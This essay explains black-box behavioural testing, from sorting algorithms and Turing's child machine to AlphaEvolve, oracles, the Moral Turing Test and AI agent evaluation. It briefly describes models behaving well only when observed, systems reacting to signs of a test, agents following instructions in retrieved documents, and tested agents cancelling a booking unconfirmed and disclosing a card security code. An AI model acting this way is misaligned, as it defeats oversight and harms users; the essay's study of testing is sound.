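# Testing systems by their behaviour when their construction is unknown

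## What does it mean to test a system by its outputs alone?

A behavioural test gives a system inputs and judges it only by its outputs. The tester treats the system as a black box, which means the test uses no knowledge of its inner workings. Those workings may be unknown, or the tester may choose to ignore them, as when a software tester can read the source code but doesn't use it.

A test that uses only a system's outputs does not depend on how the system works inside or how it was made. The same test can be applied to a program that an engineer wrote line by line, one that a computer produced by adjusting numbers to fit examples, and one that resulted from thousands of rounds of random variation and selection. People use the method because it is this general, but its generality also causes many of its difficulties.

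Sorting is a convenient small example. Take the task of putting sixteen different whole numbers in ascending order. Before any test can begin, somebody has to state which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, and that statement is the specification. Computer scientists often split it into a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. Here the precondition is that the input $x_1,\ldots,x_{16}$ consists of sixteen different whole numbers. The postcondition on the output $y_1,\ldots,y_{16}$ has two parts:

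$$y_1 < y_2 < \cdots < y_{16} \quad\text{and}\quad \{y_1,\ldots,y_{16}\} = \{x_1,\ldots,x_{16}\}.$$

Testers can easily forget to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. A program that ignores its input and always prints 1 to 16 would pass a test that checks only the order.

This specification doesn't mention loops, memory or neural networks. Sorters that can do this task have been built by each of the three main routes, which are fixed design, learning and evolutionary search. They differ greatly in what their builders know about them.

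### A sorter that somebody wrote

In fixed design, a person works out a method in advance and writes it down as instructions. Tim Peters did this in 2002 when he wrote the sorting method TimSort for the programming language Python. It later also became the default in Java and Android, and the computer scientists de Gouw and de Boer put the number of machines that use it well into the billions.

TimSort scans a list for stretches that are already in order, called runs, keeps a record of their lengths, and merges runs until only one remains. To save memory by keeping the record short, the design requires each run to be longer than the next two put together. If this rule always holds, the lengths (read backwards) grow faster than the Fibonacci numbers, so a short record is enough even for a huge list. The program checks the rule on the last three runs only, and the designers believed that this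 would keep it true of all the runs.

The builder of a hand-written program knows what each line is for and has an argument for why the whole program works, but that argument can be wrong. In 2013 de Gouw, de Boer and their collaborators tried to prove TimSort correct but could not, because checking three runs was not enough. They then constructed a list with many runs that were too short, and the program crashed on it. Checking four runs fixes the problem. They proved the repaired version correct using KeY, a tool for verifying Java programs, and the proof took more than two million inference steps.

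### A sorter that somebody trained

Learning replaces the written method with a procedure for adjusting numbers, so nobody writes down a rule for sorting. The builder chooses a neural network, a long fixed chain of arithmetic containing many adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. Training feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

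Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on exactly the sixteen-number task. The networks had two attention layers, which let each position in a list draw on information from the others. Each network trained for 60,000 rounds on 4,096 fresh random lists per round, or about 246 million lists in all. The networks reached perfect accuracy early in training.

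The researchers trained the networks on the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. When they removed the second attention layer after training, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the rest fell to about zero. The networks had learned two different methods. Those that did not need the second layer could not sort consecutive numbers, such as a shuffled 21 to 36, a weakness that random lists of sixteen hardly ever expose. They also failed on longer lists, where numbers close in value are common.

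A builder in this position knows the architecture, the training data and the value of every weight, but still does not know what method the network uses. Gatmiry and colleagues had to remove parts of their networks to discover that there were two methods, and they offer some of their explanation of each method as hypotheses.

### A sorter that evolved

Evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, many of them random or nearly so. A fitness function scores each candidate, and altered and recombined copies of the higher scorers replace the lower scorers. After enough repetitions, the scores generally rise.

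*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) applied this to sorting networks for sixteen inputs. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given places and swaps them if they are out of order. People had been competing to find short ones since 1962, when Bose and Nelson published a network with 65 steps and conjectured that nobody could do better. By 1969 the record was 60.

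Hillis ran populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. He started every network with the same 32 steps, which most of the best human designs also begin with. He scored each network by the share of lists it sorted correctly, estimated from a random sample. After each generation he kept the better half, combined parts of the survivors and made occasional random changes. The best network from these runs had 65 steps. When he let the test lists evolve as well, scoring each batch by how many failures it caused, the best network had 61.

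The builder of an evolved program knows the fitness function, the rules of variation and, in this case, the complete text of the winner, which is only 61 comparisons long. Yet in a 2016 Web of Stories interview, *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, Hillis recalled that he could see every line of his evolved sorting programs and "couldn't explain how they worked". There is no explanation to look up, because nobody ever had reasons for the steps of an evolved network. Peters did have a reason for each step of TimSort, even if one of those reasons was false.

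Fewer systems are built by a single method than these examples suggest. In the same interview, Hillis said that a program for the board game Go came from both learning and human fiddling with the number of layers and examples. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) recast the search for a faster sorting routine as a single-player game and trained a neural network to play it, and this learning produced an ordinary program.

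### Turing's child machine

The idea of judging a machine without regard to its construction is older than any of these sorters. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typed messages hide the players' looks and voices, and the verdict does not depend on how the machine was built.

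How a machine is built helps determine whether it may enter Turing's imitation game. Turing wanted to permit every kind of engineering technique and exclude human beings born in the usual way. He also wanted to admit machines whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how they work, having "applied a method which is largely experimental". He found that he could not meet all these conditions. Someone might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, which would be a great feat of technique, but he did not think people would call it constructing a thinking machine. So he dropped the demand that every technique be allowed and limited the game to digital computers.

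Turing's restriction to digital computers excludes less than it seems to, because it fixes the type of hardware but leaves open where the program comes from. He thought he was giving up little, since a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states. Towards the end of the paper, he considered where the program might come from and returned to the possibility that builders might not understand their own machine.

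Turing estimated that, at his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could play the imitation game. He therefore suggested writing a much simpler program that simulates a child's mind, and then educating it. The experimenter would teach one such child machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare the results. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it, without waiting for a chance mutation.

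This scheme uses all three routes, since somebody designs the initial structure, the machine learns through education, and the experimenter keeps or drops variants. Turing expected a machine to learn slowly from rewards and punishments alone, because he reasoned that the information reaching it could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He therefore wanted to add instructions in a symbolic language. He had taught one child machine a few things himself, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

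Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. His forecast fits well the position that Gatmiry and colleagues were in with their trained networks, and Hillis with his evolved ones.

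### AlphaEvolve, a modern mixture

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, combines the routes in a way that Turing would probably have recognised. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the division of labour as a human who defines the "What?" and a system that works out the "How?". The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the sections that may change. The user also supplies an evaluator, a piece of code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. From there the process is a loop:

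1. The software draws a parent program and some other earlier programs from a database.
2. It puts them into a prompt, along with their scores and instructions for proposing a change.
3. A language model replies with an edit to the parent program. The 2025 version used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for volume and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
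5. The new program and its score go into the database, where good programs have a chance of becoming parents in their turn.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried the system on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). They call the language model the generator and the evaluator the fitness function. The system differs from Hillis's set-up mainly in its mutations. Hillis used random changes and splices, while a language model proposes edits that follow the syntax of the code and usually have some idea behind them.

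The evaluator can be very short. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, gives the example of placing $N$ equal circles in a square of side 1 so that they are as large as possible. A candidate program outputs the centres $c_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and the evaluator returns the largest radius at which the circles fit without overlapping or leaving the square:

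$$r = \min\Big(\min_i\{x_i,\,1-x_i,\,y_i,\,1-y_i\},\ \tfrac12\min_{i<j}\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert\Big).$$

The first term is the distance from a centre to the nearest wall, and the second is half the distance between the two closest centres. How the program found the centres doesn't matter. Bérczi treats the evaluator and its fixed set of test cases as the mathematical specification of the problem. Rewriting the candidate code alters the search strategy, but rewriting the evaluator "changes the meaning of the experiment". He still had to rewrite his evaluator between runs, partly to close loopholes.

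A score like $r$ gives more information than the sorting specification, because it ranks acceptable outputs as well as separating them from unacceptable ones. These two functions should be kept separate. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for customers, advises them to give any wrong answer a failing score, however fast or efficient it is. The guide also rules out problems where a person has to assess each solution by hand, because AlphaEvolve cannot search on them.

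So a lot depends on whoever writes the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring that would steer the system towards valid solutions. The difference is probably because Georgiev and colleagues mostly chose problems with a clearly stated quantity to maximise, which much practical work lacks.

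Opinions about what the builder ends up knowing vary with how the system is used. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve had been running in Google's data centres for over a year, recovering on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and counts it as an advantage that the rule is readable code that engineers can interpret and debug. Georgiev and colleagues mostly had AlphaEvolve evolve search procedures and found those programs hard to interpret, although they could study the mathematical objects the programs found. Hillis also found that being able to read a program's code did not guarantee an explanation of it.

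### Why leave the inside out?

A seller may decline to hand over source code or weights, leaving the buyer with only the outputs to test. A customer can also keep code secret from a seller. AlphaEvolve has been available to all Google Cloud customers since July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*), and Google's software never runs a customer's evaluator. It sends out candidate programs and receives scores, so the customer can keep the scoring code private.

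Sometimes a system's internals can be inspected but are too complex to understand. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) notes that the capabilities of deep learning models have far outpaced anyone's understanding of their internal mechanisms, and it studies a single-layer network because it is small enough to analyse. Hillis gave an example from biology in his interview. Scientists have mapped every nerve cell and connection in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only a few hundred nerve cells, and he said they still could not explain how the system works.

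How a system works inside is often irrelevant to the person asking. Someone who needs sorted lists wants to know whether the lists come out sorted, how quickly and at what price. Ignoring the inside has an advantage beyond convenience, because an explanation of it can be persuasive and false. TimSort, a sorting algorithm, came with a plausible argument for its correctness, but a certain kind of list would make it crash. However, de Gouw and de Boer found that kind of list by trying to prove things about the algorithm's inner workings, so the example also supports looking inside.

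### Validating one system and selecting among many

People use behavioural tests for two purposes. Validation means using test results to support a claim about how one finished system will behave in use. Selection means using them to choose among candidate systems, or to guide the construction of one. The same tests and scoring can be used for both.

A tester who runs the finished TimSort on a thousand random lists to find out whether it is fit for use is validating it. Hillis used random lists for selection when he scored 65,536 sorting networks on them and threw half of the networks away. Training a neural network is selection in very small steps, because the error on each batch of examples determines which way the weights move. Turing's paper describes both uses of testing without distinguishing them. The experimenter judges child machines to decide which to keep, and the interrogator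 judges the adult machine.

If enough candidate systems are tested, some will do well on the particular lists in the test for reasons that do not carry over to other lists, and choosing systems by score will favour them. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose items and results played no part in building or choosing the system. Google Cloud's guide tells customers who evolve models or data pipelines to check the winners again on held-out data.

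For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of four systems built on the same plan as AlphaEvolve. They note that a high final score can come from a new algorithm, retuned constants in an old one, ideas the language model already had, or overfitting, which means fitting the quirks of the evaluator. Some of their tasks came from programming contests run by AtCoder, which keeps a private set of tests for the final ranking. When the researchers rescored the best programs on the private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems examined. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 points on the private tests.

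## How are inputs chosen and outputs judged without looking inside?

Validating one system and selecting among many both require a test. The tester states a claim about the system, divides up the inputs that the claim covers, chooses some of them, runs the system on those and judges the outputs. Choosing inputs and judging outputs are harder than running the system, which is the simplest step as long as the tester can return it to the same starting state before each input.

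A short Java program takes a person's height in metres and weight in kilograms, calculates their body mass index by dividing the weight by the square of the height, and returns a category. It should return "underweight" below 18.5, "normal" from 18.5 up to 25, "overweight" up to 30, "obese" up to 40 and "very obese" beyond that. Fraser and Walkinshaw's *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing* uses a version with a bug that makes it stop returning "normal" at 21 instead of 25. For someone 1.80 metres tall who weighs 75 kilograms, and so has an index of about 23, this version returns "overweight" instead of "normal".

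A tester who doesn't know about the bug might start from the claim that the program is right for every adult 1.5 to 2 metres tall who weighs 40 to 140 kilograms. Without those ranges, the tester would also have to decide what the program should return for a height of zero.

### Choosing the inputs

Equivalence partitioning divides the inputs into classes that the system should treat alike, and tests one member of each. The five categories suggest five classes. Fraser and Walkinshaw give one test for each, with indices of 17.5, 20.8, 26.2, 31.1 and 43.0, and the faulty program passes them all. The tests also exercise every branch in the code, so a tester who looked inside to check branch coverage would have found nothing missing. Partitioning works if the unseen program treats all members of each class alike. This program splits the "normal" class in two, and the test for that class happened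 to come from the part the program handles correctly.

Boundary value testing concentrates on the edges of the classes, because programmers who get a rule roughly right often get its limits wrong. For someone two metres tall, 100 kilograms gives an index of exactly 25. At 99 kilograms the index is 24.75 and the answer should be "normal", but the program returns "overweight", which exposes the bug. The method relies on faults lying near the edges in the specification, so it would miss one that affected only people exactly 1.73 metres tall.

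Some systems have many settings that can interact. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 combinations, and testers rarely have time for them all. Combinatorial designs use fewer tests to cover every combination of any few settings. With three switches, the four tests off-off-off, off-on-on, on-off-on and on-on-off include every on/off combination of any two switches. Six well-chosen tests do the same for ten switches. Using so few tests assumes that each failure depends on only one or two switches. The four tests would miss a failure that occurs only when all three switches are on.

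Random sampling needs no theory of how the program works. If the tester draws heights and weights evenly from the ranges in the claim, about 12% of the draws land in the faulty zone between 21 and 25, so twenty draws have about a 7% chance of missing it. Estimating how often the system will fail in use does require an assumption about the world, because the draws have to follow the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the system will meet. Real adults are concentrated in the faulty zone, so a sample of real people would probably expose this bug sooner. Random sampling is likely to miss failures on rare inputs, such as the shuffled consecutive numbers that some of Gatmiry and colleagues' networks could not sort.

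Automated search treats the choice of inputs as an optimisation problem. The software tries some inputs, scores how close each one came to causing a failure, and varies the best of them. Hillis did this when he let his test lists evolve against his sorting networks. The score has to rise gradually as inputs get closer to a failure, or the search can't tell which ones to vary. Testers with the source code can often construct such a score. If a branch requires $x \ge 10$, an input of 5 misses by 5, and an input of 8 is closer. Black-box testers have to get their score from the outputs, which may show nothing until the system fails. Search can also find faults that nobody was looking for. Fraser and Walkinshaw's search produced correlation coefficients well above 1, the maximum possible value, which revealed a bug in the machine-learning toolkit they used for scoring.

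### When is a set of tests good enough?

Testers who can see the code often measure how much of it their tests execute. In 1983 Weyuker proposed a standard that needs only inputs and outputs. Under this standard, a set of tests is adequate if someone could correctly infer from its results how the system behaves in general. Researchers call this behavioural adequacy. The five body-mass tests fall far short of this standard because nobody could work out the formula from five rows of numbers.

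Weyuker's standard required an exact model, which is usually out of reach. Fraser and Walkinshaw made it a matter of degree by borrowing the "probably approximately correct" framework, which Valiant introduced in 1984 to analyse machine learning. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a set of tests, A, from some fixed distribution $D$ and run the system on it.
2. Let a learning algorithm infer a model $h$ of the system from the results.
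3. Generate a second set, B, from the same distribution and run the system on that.
4. Count how often the model's predictions for B differ from what the system did.

The count estimates the model's error,

$$\text{error}_D(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq c(x)\,],$$

where $c(x)$ is the system's actual output. If the error is below a limit $\varepsilon$ that the tester has picked, set A is approximately adequate. The tester can then repeat the whole procedure many times. If at least a share $1-\delta$ of the sets come out approximately adequate, the method of generating tests is "probably approximately adequate".

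Fraser and Walkinshaw tried the idea on twelve small Java programs, with decision trees (nested if-then-else rules) as the models. They scored adequacy from 0 to 1 by how well the model agreed with the system on the second set. Tests designed only to execute every branch scored close to zero on many programs, and 0.05 on the body-mass program. The researchers then used evolutionary search to find test sets with high adequacy. On the body-mass program, these sets reached 0.92 but contained about 76 tests instead of 5. Across all twelve programs, the average set grew from about 7 tests to 35.

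One study tested whether higher adequacy helps to catch bugs by making small changes to each program and counting how many the tests detected. The high-adequacy sets beat the branch-covering sets on eleven of the twelve programs. Larger sets tend to catch more anyway, so a comparison with random sets of the same size is more informative. The high-adequacy sets beat those on nine programs.

The score depends on the learner as well as on the tests. One program never scored above 0.03, possibly because decision trees describe its behaviour poorly. A more serious problem is that A and B come from the same source, so a behaviour that both sets miss does not lower the score. To address this, Fraser and Walkinshaw also required the tests to execute all the code, which a tester who has only a black box cannot check. They also evolved A and B together, which could have rewarded pairs of sets for resembling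 each other. In *Testing Software Behaviour*, Walkinshaw and Fraser instead measure adequacy by cross-validation, splitting one set of tests into several parts and predicting each part from a model of the others.

Even perfect adequacy doesn't mean the system is correct. An exact model of the faulty body-mass program would include the fault, and somebody would still have to notice that a body-mass index of 23 is not overweight.

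### Deciding whether an output is right

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is acceptable. It may be a list of answers, a rule, a person or another program. For many tasks, nobody has a reliable oracle that takes few resources to use. Software researchers call this the test oracle problem.

The simplest way to judge outputs is to compare them with known answers. If a system sorts patients into categories, a doctor could record the right category for a hundred patients, and the tester would compare the system's outputs with the doctor's. But people often want a computer because they don't have the answers. For some tasks, such as sorting a list, a short program can check any output without being given the answer beforehand.

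Metamorphic relations can expose errors when nobody knows the right answer. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output must change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a particular way. For example, if a program finds the length of the shortest route between two towns and every road is two-way, it must give the same length from A to D as from D to A.

Suppose a program is meant to return the length of the shortest route between two towns, and a tester runs it from A to D on a map with four two-way roads: A–B is 2 km, B–D is 9 km, A–C is 3 km and C–D is 4 km. Unknown to the tester, the program always takes the shortest road to a town it has not yet visited. From A it goes to B, because 2 is less than 3, then has to take the 9 km road to D, and returns 11. When the tester swaps the start and the destination, the program goes from D to C, because 4 is less than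 9, then on to A, and returns 7. Because the roads are two-way, the answers should match, so at least one of them is wrong. The tester has found a fault without working out the shortest route, and would have found it just as easily on a map with a million roads if the program had given two different answers there.

Breaking the relation that distance is the same in both directions usually reveals a fault, but a faulty program can still satisfy it. A program that always returned twice the true distance would satisfy both this relation and a second one, that doubling the length of every road must double the answer. Checking the program against a known answer, from a map with a single road, would reveal the fault, so it makes sense to combine the methods. The relation also has to be true of the task. On a map with one-way streets, a correct program could give different distances in each direction.

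Testers can also run a second system on the same inputs and look for disagreements. Any disagreement means that at least one system is wrong, or that the specification allows more than one answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two programmers can misread a specification in the same way, and two networks can learn the same mistake from the same data. Testers can compare a system with an older version of itself too, though this shows only what has changed.

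Human judges can assess outputs that no rule covers, such as a summary or an apology, but they are slow and expensive. That is why Fraser and Walkinshaw made their search prefer smaller test sets when the scores were equal. Many testers now have a language model judge outputs against written criteria. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) review the mixed evidence on these model judges in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. Judges that gather their own evidence before scoring have been nearly as reliable as humans on software tasks. But on the first benchmark to compare judges of AI agents with expert labels, none did well on every type of task. Rewording the criteria without changing their meaning can change the verdict. In one experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by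 up to 90%. Richard and colleagues think model judges are better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system.

### The Moral Turing Test

Sometimes people don't agree on the specification that an oracle would check outputs against, as with moral judgment. In 2000 Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested getting round this disagreement by restricting Turing's imitation game to conversations about morality. The machine passes if interrogators cannot tell it from a person more often than chance. The test thus uses resemblance to people in place of a definition of right and wrong. This suits a field whose principal goal, according to Allen, Smit and Wallach in *Artificial Morality*, is to design artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents.

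Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that judges might recognise a machine because it behaved consistently better than people. They therefore described a comparative version of the moral Turing test, in which judges say whether either the human or the machine is less moral than the other. The machine passes if they do not rate it below the human.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test examines talk, while morality is mainly about what an agent does. A fraudster can explain very well why fraud is wrong. Allen, Varner and Zinser had considered showing judges descriptions of real actions with the identifying details removed. This would answer part of the objection, but it would not help with a machine that behaves well only when it expects someone to read the description. Using imitation to test morality is also somewhat odd, since a machine that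 sets out to pass as human has to deceive the judges.

A broader objection is that no record of behaviour would be enough. Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that a trustworthy agent must act intentionally and understand the norms that apply to it, and that somebody must be accountable for what it does. A tester can't establish accountability from outputs. Philosophers have long disputed whether understanding is anything more than the right behaviour in enough situations, and a tester can't settle that either. Bohn nevertheless defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, and continues an exchange with the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

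*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of either version, and it used a simplified form of both. The machine was GPT-4, an OpenAI model that later ones have long surpassed, so the result is dated. The researchers asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each of ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. They then paired the best human answer for each act with GPT-4's first answer.

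A sample of 286 American adults compared the pairs without being told that a computer had written any of the answers, and only seven guessed it. They rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, agreed with them more, and thought their author was the better person. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The preference was consistent but modest, with a median overall score of 1.4 in GPT-4's favour on a scale that went up to 10. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Between 58% and 82% chose correctly, depending on the pair.

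GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one on the same passages. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of its answers may have revealed that they came from a machine, but 70% of participants mentioned word choice, the same share mentioned length, and GPT-4's answers were longer on average. Participants also couldn't ask follow-up questions, and the researchers didn't ask GPT-4 to imitate a person. The study provides good evidence that people preferred GPT-4's short moral explanations to those of undergraduates, but very little evidence about how GPT-4 would have acted.

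### Testing AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with tools, and often a memory, that pursues a goal over many steps. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO military bodies, and identified eight assumptions behind the practices. They argue that agents weaken all eight, mostly by inference from the literature rather than from new experiments, but their examples are persuasive.

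Partitioning is the first technique to become less reliable. In one scenario, an agent that assigns military units proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who partitions by type of action would put both in the class "unit reassignment" and might test only the harmless one.

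Combinatorial designs need a fixed list of factors, but an agent may gain new tools or sub-agents after the test. Inputs are also harder to choose in advance, because the agent decides what to look up while it is running and may follow instructions in a document it retrieves. If the agent consults different sources when the tester changes the conditions, the tester can't easily tell whether the conditions or the sources caused a different result. Repeated runs may not be independent either, because an agent with a memory carries information from one run to the next.

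Goals make an oracle harder to define, because an agent may reorder its priorities when the situation changes or when it misunderstands its orders, and its output can be the same in both cases. Richard and colleagues recommend limiting each claim to one role under declared conditions, and judging the whole sequence of actions as well as the final result. Engineers of self-driving cars already declare the roads, weather and speeds a car should handle, and draw their tests from that declaration. A battlefield with an adversary is much harder to describe in advance.

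Testers can still do boundary testing without seeing inside a system if they first discover where the boundaries are. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, built a tester called AgentEval that can only send messages to a customer-service agent, read its replies and start a new session. It first holds 12 to 16 exploratory conversations. In one of them, it repeats an earlier request, sometimes reworded, and checks that the outcome is the same (a metamorphic relation). A language model then labels each reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation", and the software links activities that followed one another into a map. For each activity on the map, AgentEval generates tests that take the conversation to that point and then do something awkward, such as withdrawing a request or skipping an identity check.

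The researchers tried it on four simulated agents, for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank. With at most 50 boundary tests per agent, it covered between 39 and 46 different boundaries on average. When they put a summary of the map in the prompt but did not direct tests at each activity, the count fell by 2 to 7, so the gain from targeting was modest. It found faults that would matter to a customer. The airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, and the bank's agent read out the stored security code of a debit card to a caller who had just got it wrong.

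A model judge decided which of these tests the agents had failed, and a second model with access to the source code audited the verdicts. By the auditor's count, the judge wrongly failed 3 to 7% of the boundary runs in which the agent had behaved correctly. But when the researchers checked the 81 boundary failures the auditor had accepted, they could confirm only 43, so the actual rate is probably higher.

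Testers can also choose from a fixed list of tasks instead of trying to describe everything an agent might do. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) tested how well a fifth of a benchmark's tasks could represent the full set, using ten public benchmarks with published results for 12 to 101 agents on each. They adapted the old techniques to task descriptions. Their version of partitioning groups tasks by features such as topic, length and whether the text contains an error report, then takes one from each group in turn. Their version of adaptive random testing picks each new task to be as different as possible from those already chosen, because failures often cluster among similar inputs.

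On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, partitioning cut the cost of testing the agent GPT 5.2 Codex from $225 to $47, and its estimate of the agent's success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points. Nearly all of the saving came from running 100 tasks instead of 500, since 100 randomly chosen tasks cost about $45. Partitioning improved the accuracy, with a median error of 1.8 points over 13 agents, against 3.3 for random choice. It was the most accurate method on five of the ten benchmarks, but on a set of competitive programming problems its error was 13.8 points, against 4.2 for random choice. Adaptive random testing looks safer, because its median error was lower than that of random choice on seven benchmarks and at most 0.3 points higher on the other three.

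To find failures, Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of each task and ran the hardest ones first. On SWE-bench Verified, a hundred tasks chosen this way exposed a median of 53 failures, compared with 27 for a random hundred. But the success rate estimated from the harder tasks was wrong by 26 points, because a sample of hard tasks makes any agent look worse than it is. Testers therefore have to decide before choosing inputs whether they want to find faults or measure how common they are. Even an accurate estimate predicts only the score on the full benchmark, whose mix of tasks may be quite unlike the work users give the agent.

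## What can a finite number of tests prove about an unknown machine?

Every tester has to stop somewhere, and what the results prove by then depends on the form of the claim. An existence claim states that a system gives an acceptable output at least once. A universal claim states that it does so for every input in some set $X$. If $P(x)$ means that the output for input $x$ is acceptable, the two claims are

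$$\exists x \in X:\ P(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x \in X:\ P(x).$$

One passed test proves that the machine is correct for at least one input in $X$. One failure refutes the claim that it is correct for every input, but passes prove that claim only if the tests cover all of $X$. The faulty body-mass program passed all five tests and was still wrong for everybody with an index between 21 and 25.

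A claim that a system cannot do something is also universal, because it means that the system fails on every attempt, with every prompt and every budget. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports results that illustrate both forms of claim. The institute, a UK government body, tested three OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into without human help. The range's designers had followed many standard defensive practices and had not planted a weak route for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

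A single break-in would have proved that a model can compromise this network under the test conditions. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. The successes therefore don't prove that the public version of either model could break into a guarded company network.

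GPT-5.6 Sol's failures prove much less than the successes of the other two. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's caveat that Sol might have got in with more time, more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) or different prompting. With a one-day limit, a tester would have recorded at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes as failures, because its median time to break in was 42.6 hours.

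The number of attempts matters too. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed an easier range in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, a tester who made only three would see no successes about a third of the time.

Existence claims are weaker when a task is easy to guess. One correct "yes" to a yes-or-no question proves that a system can output "yes", but very little about whether it can work out the answer. Luck is a much less likely explanation for success on the easier cyber range, which had 32 steps.

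### Moore's theorem

It would be convenient if universal claims became provable for sufficiently simple machines. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied finite-state machines, which are about as simple as a machine with a memory can be. Such a machine is always in one of a finite number of states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to a next state, and both depend only on the input and the current state. In symbols, the machine has finite sets of states $Q$, inputs $I$ and outputs $O$, a starting state $q_0$, and two functions

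$$\delta: Q \times I \to Q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda: Q \times I \to O,$$

where $\delta$ gives the next state and $\lambda$ gives the output. (Moore attached outputs to states instead, which makes no difference here.) A coin-operated turnstile is an example with two states:

| State | Someone inserts a coin | Someone pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Takes the coin, becomes unlocked | Stays shut, remains locked |
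| Unlocked | Takes the coin, remains unlocked | Turns, becomes locked |

Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have given exactly the same outputs. His proof shows how to construct one. Suppose a tester has tried $L$ inputs on a turnstile, each a coin or a push, and it responded correctly every time. A second turnstile with a counter inside could respond identically to those $L$ inputs and then jam permanently, so the tester's records would not distinguish the two. The second turnstile has a finite number of states, about $2(L+1)$, because its state consists of the ordinary turnstile state and the count.

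Choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't help, since identical outputs would lead the tester to make identical choices. Resetting the machine between tests doesn't help either. Even if a reset clears the counter, the impostor can pass every test run so far by behaving differently only in longer ones.

Programmers have built impostors with counters by accident. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after being switched on for 248 days, because a software counter in the generator control units would overflow. A tester who ran the units continuously for 200 days would have missed the fault. Some systems react to signs of the test itself, which requires no counter.

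### The combination lock

Moore's impostor, a different machine that gives the same results in an experiment, needs more states as the experiment gets longer. A tester who knows that the machine being tested has few states can therefore rule out some impostors, but even a very small machine can take an impractical number of tests.

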